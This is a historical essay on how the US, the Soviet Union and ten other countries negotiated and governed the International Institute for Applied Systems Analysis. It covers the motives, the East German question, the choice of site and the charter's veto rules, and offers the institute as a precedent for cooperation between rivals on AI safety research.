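# The International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis: an East–West research institute as a precedent for AI safety cooperation

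## What IIASA was and why two rivals wanted it

The International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA) is a research institute in Laxenburg, about 15 kilometres from Vienna. Scientific bodies from the United States, the Soviet Union and ten other countries founded it in October 1972, during the Cold War, so that researchers from both blocs could work in one place on problems common to industrial countries, such as energy supply, water pollution and the management of large enterprises. Rindzevičiūtė (2016), in *The Power of Systems*, calls it the first international think tank and finds it remarkable that two opposing superpowers set it up. IIASA still operates today. Its history makes it a natural precedent for considering whether today's rivals, above all the United States and China, could work together on AI safety research, meaning technical work on preventing AI systems from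 causing serious harm.

The founding members came from seven Western countries (the United States, Canada, France, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and West Germany) and five Eastern ones (the Soviet Union, Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia, East Germany and Poland). In each country a scientific body, usually an academy, held the membership instead of the government. The government gave this "national member organization" money and political support.

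Austria provided the building, Schloss Laxenburg, a former Habsburg summer palace that had fallen into disrepair during and after the Second World War. The institute moved there in 1973, though the renovation continued until 1981. Its researchers kept to civilian subjects and did no confidential work, and its rules barred them from using classified data. The founders had agreed early on to exclude strategic topics. In *Scientific Cooperation as a Bridge Across the Cold War Divide*, McDonald (1998) considers that agreement essential, though easy to take for granted because it came so early.

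| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April–July 1966 | President Lyndon Johnson's White House issues two memoranda in favour of wider peaceful contact with the Soviet bloc |
| December 1966 | Johnson sends McGeorge Bundy, his former security adviser, to explore an East–West institute |
| June 1967 | Johnson and the Soviet premier, Aleksei Kosygin, discuss the idea at their summit in Glassboro, New Jersey |
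| October 1972 | Twelve member organizations found IIASA in London |
| 1973 | The institute moves to Laxenburg |
| 1982 | The Reagan administration withdraws American government support; a private American academy takes over the membership in January 1983 |
| 1989–1990 | The administration of George Bush renews support as the Cold War ends |
| 1991 | IIASA's Council, its governing board, adopts a plan centred on global change and economic restructuring |
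| Today | The institute continues, with the United States still a member |

Researchers from over 60 countries now work at IIASA, according to the institute's *A systems analysis legacy spanning 50 years*. Official pages differ on who holds the American membership. IIASA's *United States of America* page lists the National Science Foundation, the government agency that pays the contribution, while the National Academies' *U.S. Committee for the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA)* page lists the National Academy of Sciences.

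### Systems analysis and its appeal to planners

Systems analysis uses mathematical models and several disciplines to compare ways of handling a large, interconnected problem. Suppose two factories discharge waste into a river that runs into a bay, and the government wants less waste to reach the bay. Removing a tonne costs $2,000 at the upstream factory and $3,000 at the downstream one, so an accountant would clean up upstream. A biologist then points out that bacteria in the river break down half of the upstream waste before it reaches the bay. The upstream factory must therefore remove two tonnes, at a cost of $4,000, to keep one out of the bay, which makes cleaning up downstream cheaper.

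Neither specialist would have found that answer alone. Real problems contain many more such links, and some form loops. Cleaner water, for example, attracts more people, who produce more waste. Analysts write the links as equations, run the model under different policies and compare the results. The analyst often decides what counts as part of the "system". In the 1980s a team of chemists, biologists and economists at the institute studied water pollution in this way. By IIASA's own account, their work shaped modern water policy in Japan, the United States and the former Soviet Union.

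Systems analysis grew out of operations research, the mathematical study of military operations during the Second World War. Its practitioners mostly took a task as given and looked for the most efficient way to do it. Systems analysts also asked which problem to solve. The best known worked at the RAND Corporation, a Californian think tank with close ties to the American military, and their techniques spread from weapons planning to budgets and then to civilian policy.

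Soviet planners followed this closely. They had an entire economy to coordinate, and the State Planning Committee believed that RAND's methods had saved the Americans $14 billion between 1962 and 1965. Borrowing such methods had also become safer after Stalin's death in 1953. In 1955, three leading Soviet scientists published a defence of cybernetics, the science of control through feedback, arguing that it had nothing to do with capitalist ideology. It also helped that the new techniques were mathematical, since Soviet officials treated mathematics as politically neutral.

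American experts made a similar case. Wassily Leontief, an economist at Harvard, proposed an East–West institute for quantitative economics in 1964, arguing that countries with very different political systems faced nearly the same technical problems in allocating labour, capital and natural resources. In 1967 Bundy asked RAND's analysts for a preliminary study, and they wrote that operations research was the same in the East and the West.

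The sociologist Ida Hoos was among the contemporaries who doubted all this. As Rindzevičiūtė recounts, she criticized the reliance on cost-benefit calculations and asked in 1972 how a field so poorly defined, with results that others could not reproduce, had become so powerful. Her objection matters more for judging the research than for explaining why the institute was founded. For its founding, it was enough that officials on both sides believed in the method and could describe it as unpolitical.

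### What American officials wanted

The American motive was mainly political. From 1966 the Johnson administration pursued "bridge-building", a policy of widening peaceful contacts with the Soviet bloc. The White House set out the policy in National Security Action Memorandum 345 of April 22, 1966, a presidential instruction that dealt mostly with nuclear planning. Bridge-building started from containment, the older doctrine of holding the Soviet Union in check to bring about what the diplomat George Kennan had called "the break-up or the gradual mellowing of Soviet power". In McDonald's reconstruction, Johnson's advisers expected more contact either to make a break-up safer or to speed the mellowing. In a second memorandum, NSAM 352 of July 8, the White House told officials to develop areas of peaceful cooperation with Eastern Europe and the Soviet Union, aiming eventually for a peaceful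 settlement of the division of Germany.

The institute was a small item among many that officials were working on, including export credits, a civil air agreement, easier travel and the exchange of cloud photographs from weather satellites. The first version of the proposal came in June 1966, when a committee under the former secretary of state Dean Acheson suggested an East–West foundation or university that would teach Eastern Europeans Western agriculture, business administration and management. By the end of November Francis Bator, a White House adviser, was describing it to Johnson differently. He wrote that all advanced economies, whether capitalist, socialist or communist, had trouble running large undertakings efficiently, and he listed factories, cities, subways, air traffic, hospitals and water pollution. Soviet officials could accept an invitation to work on shared problems far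 more easily than an offer of lessons.

The Americans also led in management, so sharing their techniques could have strengthened a rival's industry. Rindzevičiūtė suggests one possible reason they shared them anyway: American officials privately did not regard the techniques as neutral. Techniques that presuppose individual choice, negotiation and markets might change the Soviet system from within once its managers began to use them. This is her interpretation, but it fits the hopes behind bridge-building and a *New York Times* report from the time of the founding, in which officials in Washington conceded privately that they hoped such steps would eventually liberalize the communist systems.

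Public descriptions of the institute left out its political purpose. Bundy's widely circulated report on his 1967 consultations in Europe argued for the institute solely on the merits of its research. The National Academy of Sciences' 1972 press release mentioned that the idea had begun in the White House, but not the aim of building a bridge between East and West.

### What Soviet officials wanted

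The central figure in Moscow was Jermen Gvishiani, deputy chairman of the State Committee for Science and Technology and Kosygin's son-in-law. He had written on American management theory and wanted Soviet managers to learn from it. At a meeting in Rome in October 1968, he said he was particularly interested in modern forecasting, which Soviet planners hoped to use in their work.

Computers were another attraction for the Soviet Union. Western governments restricted the export of advanced machines to the country, and in 1969 the Soviet government gave up its own computer designs to copy IBM's. Gvishiani wrote in his memoirs of the hope that the institute would give Soviet scholars access to computer technology under embargo. Rindzevičiūtė accepts that this was an important reason but not the only one, because Soviet economists had been looking for better ways to plan since the late 1950s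 and were interested in the methods themselves.

Gvishiani and Kosygin also wanted regular contact with the West, for trade and technology, and they had a doctrine that made it ideologically acceptable. The theory of the "scientific-technical revolution", which the Soviet leadership took up in the mid-1950s, held that automation and computing were transforming both capitalist and communist societies. American modernization theorists held a similar view but expected the Soviet Union to end up resembling the West, while Soviet ideologues expected the West to arrive at socialism. Each side could therefore approve of exchange because it assumed that the other would come to adopt its system.

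The Soviet leadership also had a diplomatic motive, because the institute could raise East Germany's standing by seating its scientists beside West Germany's. The United States did not recognize East Germany, and West Germany opposed its full and equal participation in international institutions. In McDonald's account, the chance to raise East Germany's standing would have appealed greatly to the top of the Soviet government, though Gvishiani thought it unwise to press for too much too soon. The Americans also preferred to set aside the question of East German participation at first, but it was still central to the talks. The negotiators avoided the problem by making the institute nongovernmental.

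### Why different aims helped

The two governments wanted the same institute for different reasons. McDonald thinks this made agreement easier, and that the founding depended more on fitting different interests together than on finding identical ones. When two parties want the same scarce thing, one gains only if the other loses, but when their priorities differ, each can give up what it values less and both can gain. The Americans cared most about choosing the director, who would run the research, and the Soviets about choosing the chairman of the Council, so each could fill the post it cared about most. Both sides also believed the Soviets could learn about management from the Americans, and key people in both capitals thought everyone would benefit if they did. Western researchers would get a chance to learn about the East, and Eastern researchers would get a chance to live in the West.

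McDonald adds, however, that symmetry helps governments sell an agreement at home, even where asymmetry made the agreement possible. Each government could defend equal treatment of the two superpowers to its many domestic critics. Officials in Washington and Moscow feared spies or preferred to spend the money on research at home, and some saw no value in better East–West understanding. Officials in Moscow also feared defections and brainwashing.

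But people who dislike an unequal exchange can call it a gift to the other side, and "lack of reciprocity" was among the reasons that American officials gave for withdrawing support in 1982. The two sides' deeper hopes were also partly opposed, since many Americans expected the new methods to loosen the Soviet system and Soviet leaders expected them to make it work better. The founders did not have to settle who was right. Rindzevičiūtė, drawing on the social psychologist Karl Weick, argues that opponents can cooperate without common values if they pursue similar goals and find each other predictable. Still, this is an inference from one successful negotiation. Comparing it with attempts that failed despite complementary interests would help show how much such interests contribute.

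McDonald judges it highly unlikely that anyone would have founded the institute as a bridge between East and West without the promise of good research. He thinks it probably would not have been founded for the research alone either, though he found less support for this in the documents. That would be expected if the negotiators had learned not to write about the political motive.

### The evidence and its slant

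Most of what English-language readers know about the founding comes from two works. McDonald wrote his case study while he was on the staff of IIASA. He used American government papers, the files of a lawyer on the American negotiating team and interviews with 15 people, most of whom had helped to found, run or represent the institute. His account is detailed and close to the events, but he acknowledges that it gives an American perspective, because American documents were much easier to obtain, and that a complete and balanced history had still to be written. His verdict that the institute "certainly succeeded" as a bridge should be read with his choice of witnesses in mind. The only dissent he found was in the 1988 autobiography of Solly Zuckerman, the British government scientist who had chaired the planning. Zuckerman thought there was so far "little to boast about" in East–West understanding.

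Rindzevičiūtė, a historian with no such tie to the institute, worked in two Russian state archives as well as IIASA's own and interviewed 35 scientists and administrators. She had good reasons to keep them anonymous, but readers cannot check who said what. Soviet records of the negotiations were scarce, so she relies partly on Gvishiani's memoirs for his intentions. Soviet officials had filed the papers she did find under cooperation with the United States, not under multilateral bodies. This suggests that they saw the institute as a deal between two powers, whereas the Americans liked to stress its wider membership. She also argues that Soviet scholars helped develop the new methods, and disputes the idea that knowledge simply flowed from West to East.

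The institute's own short histories are useful for dates but less reliable on causes. IIASA presents the founding as six years of effort by Johnson and Kosygin, although Johnson left office in January 1969 and the Nixon administration completed the negotiations. On the same page, it describes the research as "completely unconstrained by political or national self-interest". But according to McDonald, in December 1989 the White House named global change and economic restructuring as its priorities for the institute's research, and eighteen months later the Council adopted a plan built around those two subjects.

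## How six years of negotiation produced a charter

### Johnson, Bundy and Gvishiani

President Johnson could have announced the institute as early as June 1966. He was due to address a delegation of Austrian businessmen in the White House Rose Garden on June 15, and Francis Bator suggested that he use the speech to propose an East–West institute of management. Johnson liked the idea, but his secretary of state, Dean Rusk, worried that it would undercut the American policy of not recognizing East Germany. Rusk wanted to consult the NATO allies first and present the institute as a joint Western proposal. Johnson decided to wait. He announced seven new initiatives in his main speech on bridge-building that October, but the institute was not among them.

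Bator raised it again on November 30. He advised Johnson not to fix the details in advance, since that would offend both the allies and the Eastern Europeans. He also suggested having McGeorge Bundy conduct "a real consultation, not a hard sell". Johnson agreed, provided Bator cleared it with Rusk. Bundy had by then left the White House to become president of the Ford Foundation, a private charity, so he could sound out other governments without formally speaking for his own. Ambassador Llewellyn Thompson told Soviet officials about Bundy's appointment before the public announcement in mid-December, hoping for a friendlier reaction.

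Bundy spent the first months of 1967 talking to academics, business leaders, members of Congress and the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. In April he reported to Bator that the idea was worth pursuing and that the Soviet government had invited him to visit. In May and June he went to London, Moscow, Paris, Bonn and Rome, and found interest ranging "from considerable to great". He also made the project multilateral from early on. McDonald says Bundy did so because a wider membership would make it easier to build a prestigious institute and would make it more stable than one with only two members. Riska-Campbell, in *Managing Systemic Convergence*, argues that historians have generally missed the multilateral side of bridge-building because they treat it as a set of bilateral dealings with Eastern Europe.

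Johnson and Kosygin met at Glassboro from June 23 to 25, 1967, in the first summit between their countries in six years. Tibor Vasko, who later signed the charter for Czechoslovakia, explained the choice of town in recollections published by IIASA. Kosygin was in New York for the United Nations debate on the Six-Day War, and protocol prevented either leader from visiting the other. The diplomats therefore chose a college town halfway between New York and Washington, at 16 hours' notice.

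The two leaders spoke only briefly about the institute, but Kosygin went home in favour of it. He told Gvishiani, his son-in-law, that he would not let the Soviet bureaucracy bury the project, and he offered to contact Johnson personally if necessary. A proposal then went to the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee. Rindzevičiūtė, who takes this account from Gvishiani's memoirs, adds that the decision to make him the Soviet negotiator came "unusually quickly". Gvishiani also wrote that he first heard of the institute from Kosygin after Glassboro. This is hard to reconcile with McDonald's chronology, in which Bundy had visited Moscow by then and Gvishiani was to be his counterpart. In both versions, the project had the premier's protection from the summer of 1967.

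### Sussex and the East German question

Rusk's worry remained. In August 1967 Bundy asked the White House whether he should tell the Soviets that the two Germanies could not have equal treatment. The answer was no, because Washington had not worked out its own position and did not want to delay the talks. In January 1968 Gvishiani told Thompson that he too wanted a way around the problem.

Governments usually set up an international organization by signing a treaty, and each state that signs becomes a member. This made East Germany's membership a problem. If West Germany or the United States signed a treaty with East Germany, it would implicitly recognize East Germany as a state, but excluding East Germany would mean the Soviet Union was joining a body that seated only one of the two Germanies.

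This became a pressing problem when the first planning meeting was arranged. Bundy encouraged the British to host it, and in February 1968 Solly Zuckerman, chief scientific adviser to Prime Minister Harold Wilson, sent invitations to a conference of experts at the University of Sussex. The United States, the Soviet Union, France, Italy and West Germany could each send four people, who would attend as individuals without committing their governments to anything. Gvishiani immediately objected that East Germany had not been invited although West Germany had. Zuckerman hinted that the Soviet team could include an East German, an arrangement he had already cleared with the West German Foreign Ministry.

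It seemed to have worked until just before the meeting, when the Soviets cabled that they, the Poles and the East Germans would stay away because of tension over Berlin. In October, Gvishiani gave a somewhat different explanation, saying that the question of East German participation had taken on "an unnecessary level of importance" when it became known that a West German team was coming.

The Western experts met anyway, from June 16 to 20. Howard Raiffa, a Harvard specialist in decision-making, was advising Bundy and later became the institute's first director. He recalled in a 1992 talk that the group discussed starting without the Soviets, concluded that nobody would take such an institute seriously, and went home believing the project was over. He remembered hearing nothing from Moscow until November, when Gvishiani asked why there was "no more action".

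The letters in McDonald's account show a much shorter silence. Gvishiani wrote to Bundy on July 12, within days of receiving the Sussex report, to stress Soviet interest. Soon afterwards he repeated the message in Paris to Aurelio Peccei, the industrialist who represented Italy in the talks. Letters from the time are better evidence than a recollection 24 years later, and they suggest that the Soviets stayed away from one meeting but were still interested in the institute.

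In August 1968 the Soviet Union and its allies invaded Czechoslovakia. The invasion had no evident effect on the talks, and by October Gvishiani was in Rome with Zuckerman and Peccei, urging them to concentrate on methods and avoid politics. One likely reason the talks continued is that no government had publicly committed itself, so none needed to make a show of withdrawing.

Bundy, Gvishiani, Zuckerman and Peccei met in Vienna on December 8 and agreed on an aide-memoire, an informal diplomatic record. It satisfied Gvishiani's three main concerns, that the institute should be nongovernmental, scientific in spirit and open to countries beyond the initiators. According to Raiffa, making the institute nongovernmental settled the East German crisis. Gvishiani had pushed for East German membership, but the Americans could not agree to sit with a state they did not recognize. Both could accept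 an institute in which states were not members.

Representatives of the academies would sign the charter, and governments would pay only indirectly. In the United States, the National Science Foundation would fund the National Academy of Sciences, a private body, which would pay the institute. When the planners met in Paris in 1971, the Max Planck Society sent a representative from West Germany and the German Academy of Sciences in Berlin sent one from East Germany, so neither government had to take a position on the other's status.

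Nobody in the talks took this to mean independence from government. Bundy told Henry Kissinger that the Soviets had almost certainly made a governmental decision and wished to proceed in "what they choose to call a 'nongovernmental' way".

### From Bundy to Handler

The project lost its presidential backing when Richard Nixon took office in January 1969. On February 7 Bundy told Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, that it would probably die unless Nixon mentioned it on his coming trip to Europe. That month, in *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)*, Kissinger told Nixon that the cost was small, at no more than $2.5 million a year for the American share, and the possible benefits fairly large. Nixon only had to tell Wilson that he was still considering the idea. Nixon approved and wrote underneath that he should just indicate agreement,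 as it was "not worth discussion".

In April Bundy met Gvishiani in New York and came away believing that Moscow had decided to join. Kissinger reported this in a second memorandum of the same title and added a diplomatic reason for continuing, which was that the Soviets might misinterpret an American withdrawal. He recommended keeping Bundy for at least the next round because the foreign negotiators knew and trusted him. Nixon initialled his approval. Bundy's confidence was somewhat premature. Gvishiani recalled in his memoirs that in 1969 he and Mstislav Keldysh, president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, still doubted that the institute would ever exist.

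The main bargain came in Moscow that summer. Zuckerman's record dates the meeting to July 10 and 11, although Raiffa placed it in June. By Raiffa's account, little happened until Gvishiani, Bundy and a few others went for a walk in the woods. There they agreed that the institute would work in English, which Gvishiani himself proposed, that an American would be director and a Soviet would chair the Council, and that the site would be in Britain.

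Zuckerman's written record covered the structure of the institute and said there would be eight founding members, but it left out the understanding that the institute would have an American director, a Soviet chairman and a British site. Charles Maechling, the lawyer on the later American team, told McDonald that nobody ever informed Bundy's successor of this understanding, and that the successor would not have felt bound by it. The team still expected an American director and a Soviet chairman, and the institute got both, but it was not located in Britain.

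The negotiators hoped to gather the founding members in London in November 1969. But Willy Brandt became West German chancellor in October, and they needed time to secure his government's consent to East German participation. Bundy presented the plan to Kissinger and other senior US officials in the second half of 1969, according to the *Memorandum From Secretary of State Rogers to President Nixon*. On October 7 Nixon directed the head of the National Science Foundation to arrange financial and administrative support and to consult Congress.

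Philip Handler, president of the National Academy of Sciences, then replaced Bundy. Raiffa was in the room when Bundy discussed the change with Kissinger by telephone. Bundy and Kissinger thought it would embarrass a Republican administration if Bundy, who had served two Democratic presidents, signed on its behalf. Raiffa was the only member of Bundy's team to join Handler's, because people thought he was apolitical. Rindzevičiūtė dates the handover to 1967, but White House papers show Bundy still in charge in April 1969, and she herself writes that he met Gvishiani that month.

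Handler made his first round of visits in May 1970. In Moscow, Gvishiani's team asked for a site in Vienna and a Soviet deputy director to balance the American director. They also hinted at an exemption from the American embargo on computer exports, but Handler's side chose not to take the hint seriously. The two sides still disagreed about the site, about the director's powers, particularly over hiring, and about how much research should deal with methods and how much with practical problems.

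Zuckerman formally chaired the planning, but Gvishiani wanted the Americans and the Soviets to keep control between them. According to Rindzevičiūtė, officials in Moscow drew up the list of Eastern countries to invite and did not reveal it until the very end. This fits the Soviet view of the institute as a deal between two powers. By 1970 the Europeans mainly provided meeting rooms, competing sites for the institute, and Zuckerman as chairman.

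Handler sent Gvishiani a draft charter in January 1971, and the two men revised it by letter. On October 11 and 12, representatives of eight member institutions met in Paris under Zuckerman and went through the draft article by article. They agreed on most of it, including the wording on membership, funding and voting.

They also decided to invite Canada and Japan. The Americans thought it would be embarrassing to have an institute for industrial societies without Japan, and Zuckerman replied that in that case Canada and Australia had as good a claim. Adding two Western members meant adding two Eastern ones, which by the founding were Bulgaria and Czechoslovakia. Japan seemed uninterested, and Raiffa's visit to Tokyo appeared to achieve nothing, but a month before the signing the Japanese cabled to ask where to send their money.

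Disputes over wording caused some of the delay. The Sussex meeting had called the project a centre for "problems common to advanced industrialized societies", and the Soviets, who had not been there, disliked the phrase. They then questioned "common problems", "research", and whether it should be a centre or an institute. Raiffa said he suggested the eventual name because nobody would know what it meant. Nixon's instruction of October 1969 already used it.

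The draft charter still contained the phrase "advanced societies". The Soviets wanted it removed, but the State Department threatened to withhold funding if it was. The negotiators took six months to agree on "modern societies". They then sent the text to the French Foreign Ministry for checking, and its lawyers underlined "modern societies" and asked what it meant, which added another three months.

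### What the nongovernmental form did, and where it stopped

The nongovernmental form helped with more than the question of East Germany. In Moscow it kept the project largely clear of the Foreign Ministry, which gave Gvishiani more room to bargain and meant less bureaucracy for the Soviet scientists who would eventually take part. McDonald's main source for this is Gvishiani himself, who had good reason to value an arrangement that left him in charge. But his account fits how quickly he could concede points. He offered English as the only official language during a walk, which a foreign ministry delegation would have been unlikely to do.

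The form also changed how people could talk. When Handler, Gvishiani, Zuckerman and a French official, Philippe Richer, met in London on December 3, 1970, they described the meeting as "completely informal and unofficial". All four then confirmed for the record that they had explicit authority to negotiate for their governments. Neither an ordinary meeting of academics nor formal diplomacy would have combined informality with authority in this way. Each man could explore a compromise without binding anyone, and the others knew that his agreement would carry weight.

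Keeping the talks quiet limited the governments' risk of embarrassment. Bundy advised Washington to proceed discreetly so that neither the White House nor the State Department would suffer if the venture went wrong. When Leontief asked about the plans in 1969, Bundy told him not to raise the matter as a member of Pugwash, the scientists' movement for disarmament, because talks with fairly senior Soviet officials had reached a delicate stage.

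Informality had limits. The State Department had influence over the money, so it could still hold up the charter over a phrase. Informal agreements were also vulnerable when new people took over, as the fate of the Moscow understanding showed.

The nongovernmental form may not have been necessary. Gvishiani and his assistant Andrei Bykov reported that after the founding Brandt told Wilson he would have supported East German participation even in an intergovernmental institute. The two Germanies formally recognized each other on December 21, 1972, less than three months after the charter, so the problem was nearly resolved. McDonald argues that the negotiators could not have counted on this during the talks. Brandt's remark is also second-hand and was easy to make afterwards. While the negotiators were choosing a site, his officials refused to sign an intergovernmental agreement that included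 East Germany.

### Why the institute went to Austria

In 1967 the Americans did not want Vienna. RAND's preliminary study that year had recommended a politically stable country outside both military alliances, and named Austria, Sweden and Switzerland as candidates. But Bundy's team heard in Western capitals that neutral cities had too few scholars, and in August the White House raised no objection to London or Paris. In May 1969 the team asked American academics whether they would work at the centre and where. Vienna ranked very low, though McDonald cites only four replies about location.

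The British government was willing to sponsor the institute in London, and the walk in the woods seemed to have settled the choice. Then, in the early 1970s, Britain expelled about a hundred Soviet diplomats. Raiffa remembered this as the end of the British site, and credited the French with rescuing the negotiations afterwards. The expulsions were probably not the only reason, because Gvishiani's team was pressing for Vienna by May 1970. The team's reasons were mostly practical. Vienna was neutral, nearby and cheap to live in, had few strikes and already housed other international organizations, and the Austrian government was offering buildings and favourable tax treatment. West Germany, which had made its own offer, had come to support Vienna by June 1971. By October, only Austria and France were still in contention.

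The French offered a former NATO headquarters at Fontainebleau, near Paris. It was handsome and full of historic rooms and tapestries, but when Raiffa's committee asked whether it could put up blackboards, install computers and make a library, the committee was told that everything had to stay as it was. The cost of renovation also kept rising, and by the end of February 1972 the French had withdrawn the offer. They proposed to build a new institute in Lyon or Marseille instead. Austria's palace at Laxenburg was dilapidated, but the institute could alter it, and Austrian money would make it much cheaper than any French site.

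The legal obstacle to locating the institute in France was tax. With staff from a dozen countries, the institute wanted exemption from taxes and customs duties, which Austria was ready to grant. French officials said they could match this only under a formal agreement between governments. Such an agreement would have revived the problem of recognizing East Germany, which the nongovernmental form had removed, because the East German academy was to be a founding member. The State Department refused any treaty. The French then suggested a treaty between Poland and Italy alone, from which the others would benefit. The Americans agreed, but West Germany refused because even this would implicitly recognize East Germany.

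McDonald's documents give only two reasons for choosing Austria, cost and the treaty. According to Raiffa's longer account, France and West Germany were in trade negotiations at the time, and the French offered better terms if West Germany would accept a French site. West Germany agreed, and in the summer of 1972 Raiffa started learning French. Just before the decisive vote, the French ambassador went to the White House to ask for a postponement so that France could improve its offer.

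If Raiffa remembered this correctly, Bonn was willing to trade away its objection, and the treaty problem was less absolute than the official reasons suggest. But his is the only account of the trade deal, and he placed the vote in October, whereas the site committee's record dates it to September 6. The American refusal is better documented. In June and July 1972, Handler and his staff were still telling the French embassy and the Royal Society by letter that the institute had to remain nongovernmental.

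The American and Soviet negotiators, Handler and Gvishiani, had nearly agreed on Vienna by March, before the vote. They kept this private to preserve their bargaining position and give France every chance to compete. Rindzevičiūtė's statement that both the Americans and the Soviets preferred Vienna is accurate for 1972, but in earlier years American negotiators argued for London or Paris.

The choice of Austria made recruitment harder. Around the time of the vote, the National Academy of Sciences asked American scientists which country they preferred. The result was close, but many who favoured France said they would not go to Austria, and some, mainly Jewish scientists, were concerned about anti-Semitism there. Raiffa still thought Austria was the right choice, as much for its symbolism as for the reception its leaders gave the institute.

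### The signing, and what carried the talks

The founders met at the Royal Society in London on October 3 and 4, 1972. Vasko remembered signing in a hurry in the corridor. The signing was partly symbolic because the charter still needed an annex on payments in local currencies. According to the Canadian signatory, Rennie Whitehead, Gvishiani opened the first Council meeting by announcing that English would be the only official language. When a Soviet member began in Russian, Gvishiani interrupted him after one sentence. When a French delegate then tried French, Gvishiani asked whether he couldn't speak English too, if the Russians could.

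McDonald judged that political backing from the top seemed to matter most at the beginning of the talks, and the promise of good research most at the end. The first claim is well supported. Bator's idea stalled in the summer of 1966 because Johnson would not override Rusk, and it advanced in November because Johnson approved it. In Moscow, Kosygin's backing got the proposal through the Politburo.

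Political backing still mattered late in the negotiations. In February 1969, Bundy thought the project would die without a sign of support from Nixon. That autumn, the negotiators delayed the founding meeting while they waited for Brandt's government, and in 1972 the choice of site depended on what the American and West German governments would sign. But the leaders' role became smaller. Johnson had started the project and Kosygin had promised to protect it, whereas Nixon only needed to initial some memoranda and allow the funding. In May 1972, shortly before Nixon met the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, Handler told the White House science office that it was welcome to mention the institute at the summit but that he did not feel strongly about it.

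Scientific promise is a weaker explanation for how the negotiations ended. Good researchers were involved. Kenneth Arrow, one of the leading economists of the period, chaired Handler's advisory committee, and Raiffa was recruiting in European capitals by June 1972, before the institute had a home. Their involvement gave the negotiators a reason to finish, but it did not settle the last disputes, which were about rent, taxes, recognition and appointments. On appointments, the Soviets gave way over the approval of research leaders. McDonald himself attributes this to personality, since Gvishiani had come to believe that he could work with Raiffa.

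The scientific case was made early. Bundy based his 1967 report on it, and the Western experts at Sussex turned to it when the Soviets failed to appear. Throughout the negotiations, it gave officials a respectable reason to keep talking when politics went badly. They could use it this way without believing it, so the documents cannot show how much they did.

Continuity among the negotiators may explain as much as either factor. Gvishiani led for the Soviets throughout, Zuckerman chaired the planning from 1968, and Raiffa worked for both American teams. Leena Riska-Campbell's 608-page study of the founding, based on archives and interviews, focuses on such people. Autio-Sarasmo (2013), reviewing the book in *Kylmää sotaa ja systeemianalyysiä*, notes that the project survived changes of president and of foreign policy, and that much was possible during the Cold War when people who believed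 in it, such as Bundy, pushed it forward. The reviewer also finds that the book relies heavily on a mass of information, with too little analysis to guide readers through it.

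## Governance, voting and money

Each national member organization had a seat on the institute's Council, which had a Soviet chairman. An American director hired the researchers and ran their work. In *Science Diplomacy*, Roger Levien also lists a Conference that met every three years. Levien came from RAND and succeeded Raiffa as director in 1975.

In 1970 the planners were discussing a more elaborate structure, with a Conference that had one seat for every country and a smaller Council on which some countries would sit permanently and others in turn. McDonald likens this to the United Nations. The Conference would only have given advice, so a country without a Council seat would have had little say in important decisions. The founders presumably dropped the idea because a Council that included all twelve countries was still small enough.

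### What each side wanted from the split

The Soviets argued for a powerful Council and the Americans for a director with broad discretion, so each side wanted more power for the post it expected to fill. They disagreed most about hiring. Western countries wanted to leave it entirely to the director. Soviet and Eastern European negotiators proposed a quota for each country and wanted the national organizations to have a strong say in which of their citizens the institute recruited. Officials in Moscow worried about defections, which gave them a reason to want control over who went to Austria. The Americans wanted to attract leading researchers, which would have been hard if the director could not choose his own staff.

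In the end the director controlled appointments, while the Council admitted members, set dues and decided long-term strategy. The director could propose a strategy but needed the Council to adopt it. In *Long-Range Policy Options for IIASA*, Raiffa (1974) set out the choices for a Council meeting later that month and called strategy the most critical item on the agenda.

Directors served three-year terms, which the Council could renew. Raiffa served one term and Levien two, and the ecologist C.S. Holling followed in 1981. Gvishiani chaired the Council from the founding until June 1987, according to the SourceWatch wiki page *International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis*. The Soviet side therefore had the same chairman for nearly fifteen years, and he had negotiated the charter himself, while each new director had to learn how the Council worked.

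According to IIASA's governance page, the Council now has formal power to approve the budget, the strategy and the areas of research, and to appoint the director general and three other senior officers.

### The clauses of the charter

The hiring rules in Article XI, Section 6 are the only part of the 1972 charter that McDonald quotes directly. They contained what was left of the Eastern proposal for quotas. Two-thirds of the research scholars had to come from countries with a member organization, and each member organization was entitled to have at least one scholar chosen from its list of nominees. With twelve members, this reserved twelve places. The director chose among the nominees and could fill up to a third of the posts from anywhere in the world.

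McDonald says the charter called for regular annual contributions without restrictions, so a member could not pay only for the projects it liked or skip years. This protected the director's freedom to plan, since he knew roughly how much money he would have and could move it between projects.

The terms of membership are clearer for recent years than for 1972. IIASA revised its charter in 1979, 2008 and 2022, according to UIA, a directory of international organizations. Under the rules as IIASA described them in 2017, any country could join through one professional institution that represented the relevant scholars, subscribed to the charter and paid its dues. The Council voted on applications and on ending memberships. In November 2017 the Council demoted India to observer because of unpaid dues, but India could return to full membership once it paid them.

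Members could apparently leave just by giving notice. The American academy told the institute in the spring of 1982 that it would withdraw at the end of the year, and it did. In 2017 the Council noted "with regret" that Australia's member organization would not continue in 2018. Neither organization needed the other members' consent. Because the governments had signed nothing, a country's membership could end without any diplomatic act.

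### How many votes blocked a decision

Seven of the twelve founding members were Western and five were Eastern, so the West could have won every vote under simple majority voting. In 1970 the negotiators agreed that a decision would need four-fifths of the members. In the Paris draft of October 1971 they replaced this with a simple majority of the Council, provided that the majority included three-fourths of the founding members.

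The charter probably adopted the Paris rule. McDonald does not quote the charter's voting clause, but he reports that by the end of February 1972 the founders had agreed on everything except the site and the approval of research leaders. He mentions no later change to the voting, and he lists "mutual vetoes for East and West" among the institute's important features in 1972.

A proposal needed the support of three-fourths of the twelve founders, so nine had to vote for it and any four could block it. The five Eastern founders could block a proposal even if one of them voted for it, and the seven Western founders could do so even if three did. To pass a proposal, the West needed at least two Eastern votes and the East needed at least four Western ones.

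This rule gave each bloc a veto, but neither superpower could block a proposal alone. The Soviet Union needed the votes of three of its four allies, which it could normally expect. The United States needed three of the other six Western founders and would have had to persuade them. Britain, France, Italy and West Germany had four votes between them, enough to defeat a proposal that both superpowers supported. Gvishiani is unlikely to have intended this, since he wanted the two superpowers to control the institute together.

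Five more countries had joined by 1977: Austria, Hungary, Sweden, Finland and the Netherlands. The table compares the two rules before and after they joined.

| Rule | 12 members, 1972 | 17 members, 1977 |
|---|---|---|
| Four-fifths of all members (1970) | 10 votes to pass, 3 to block | 14 votes to pass, 4 to block |
| Simple majority, including three-fourths of founders (1971) | 9 founders to pass, 4 founders to block | 9 founders to pass, 4 founders to block |

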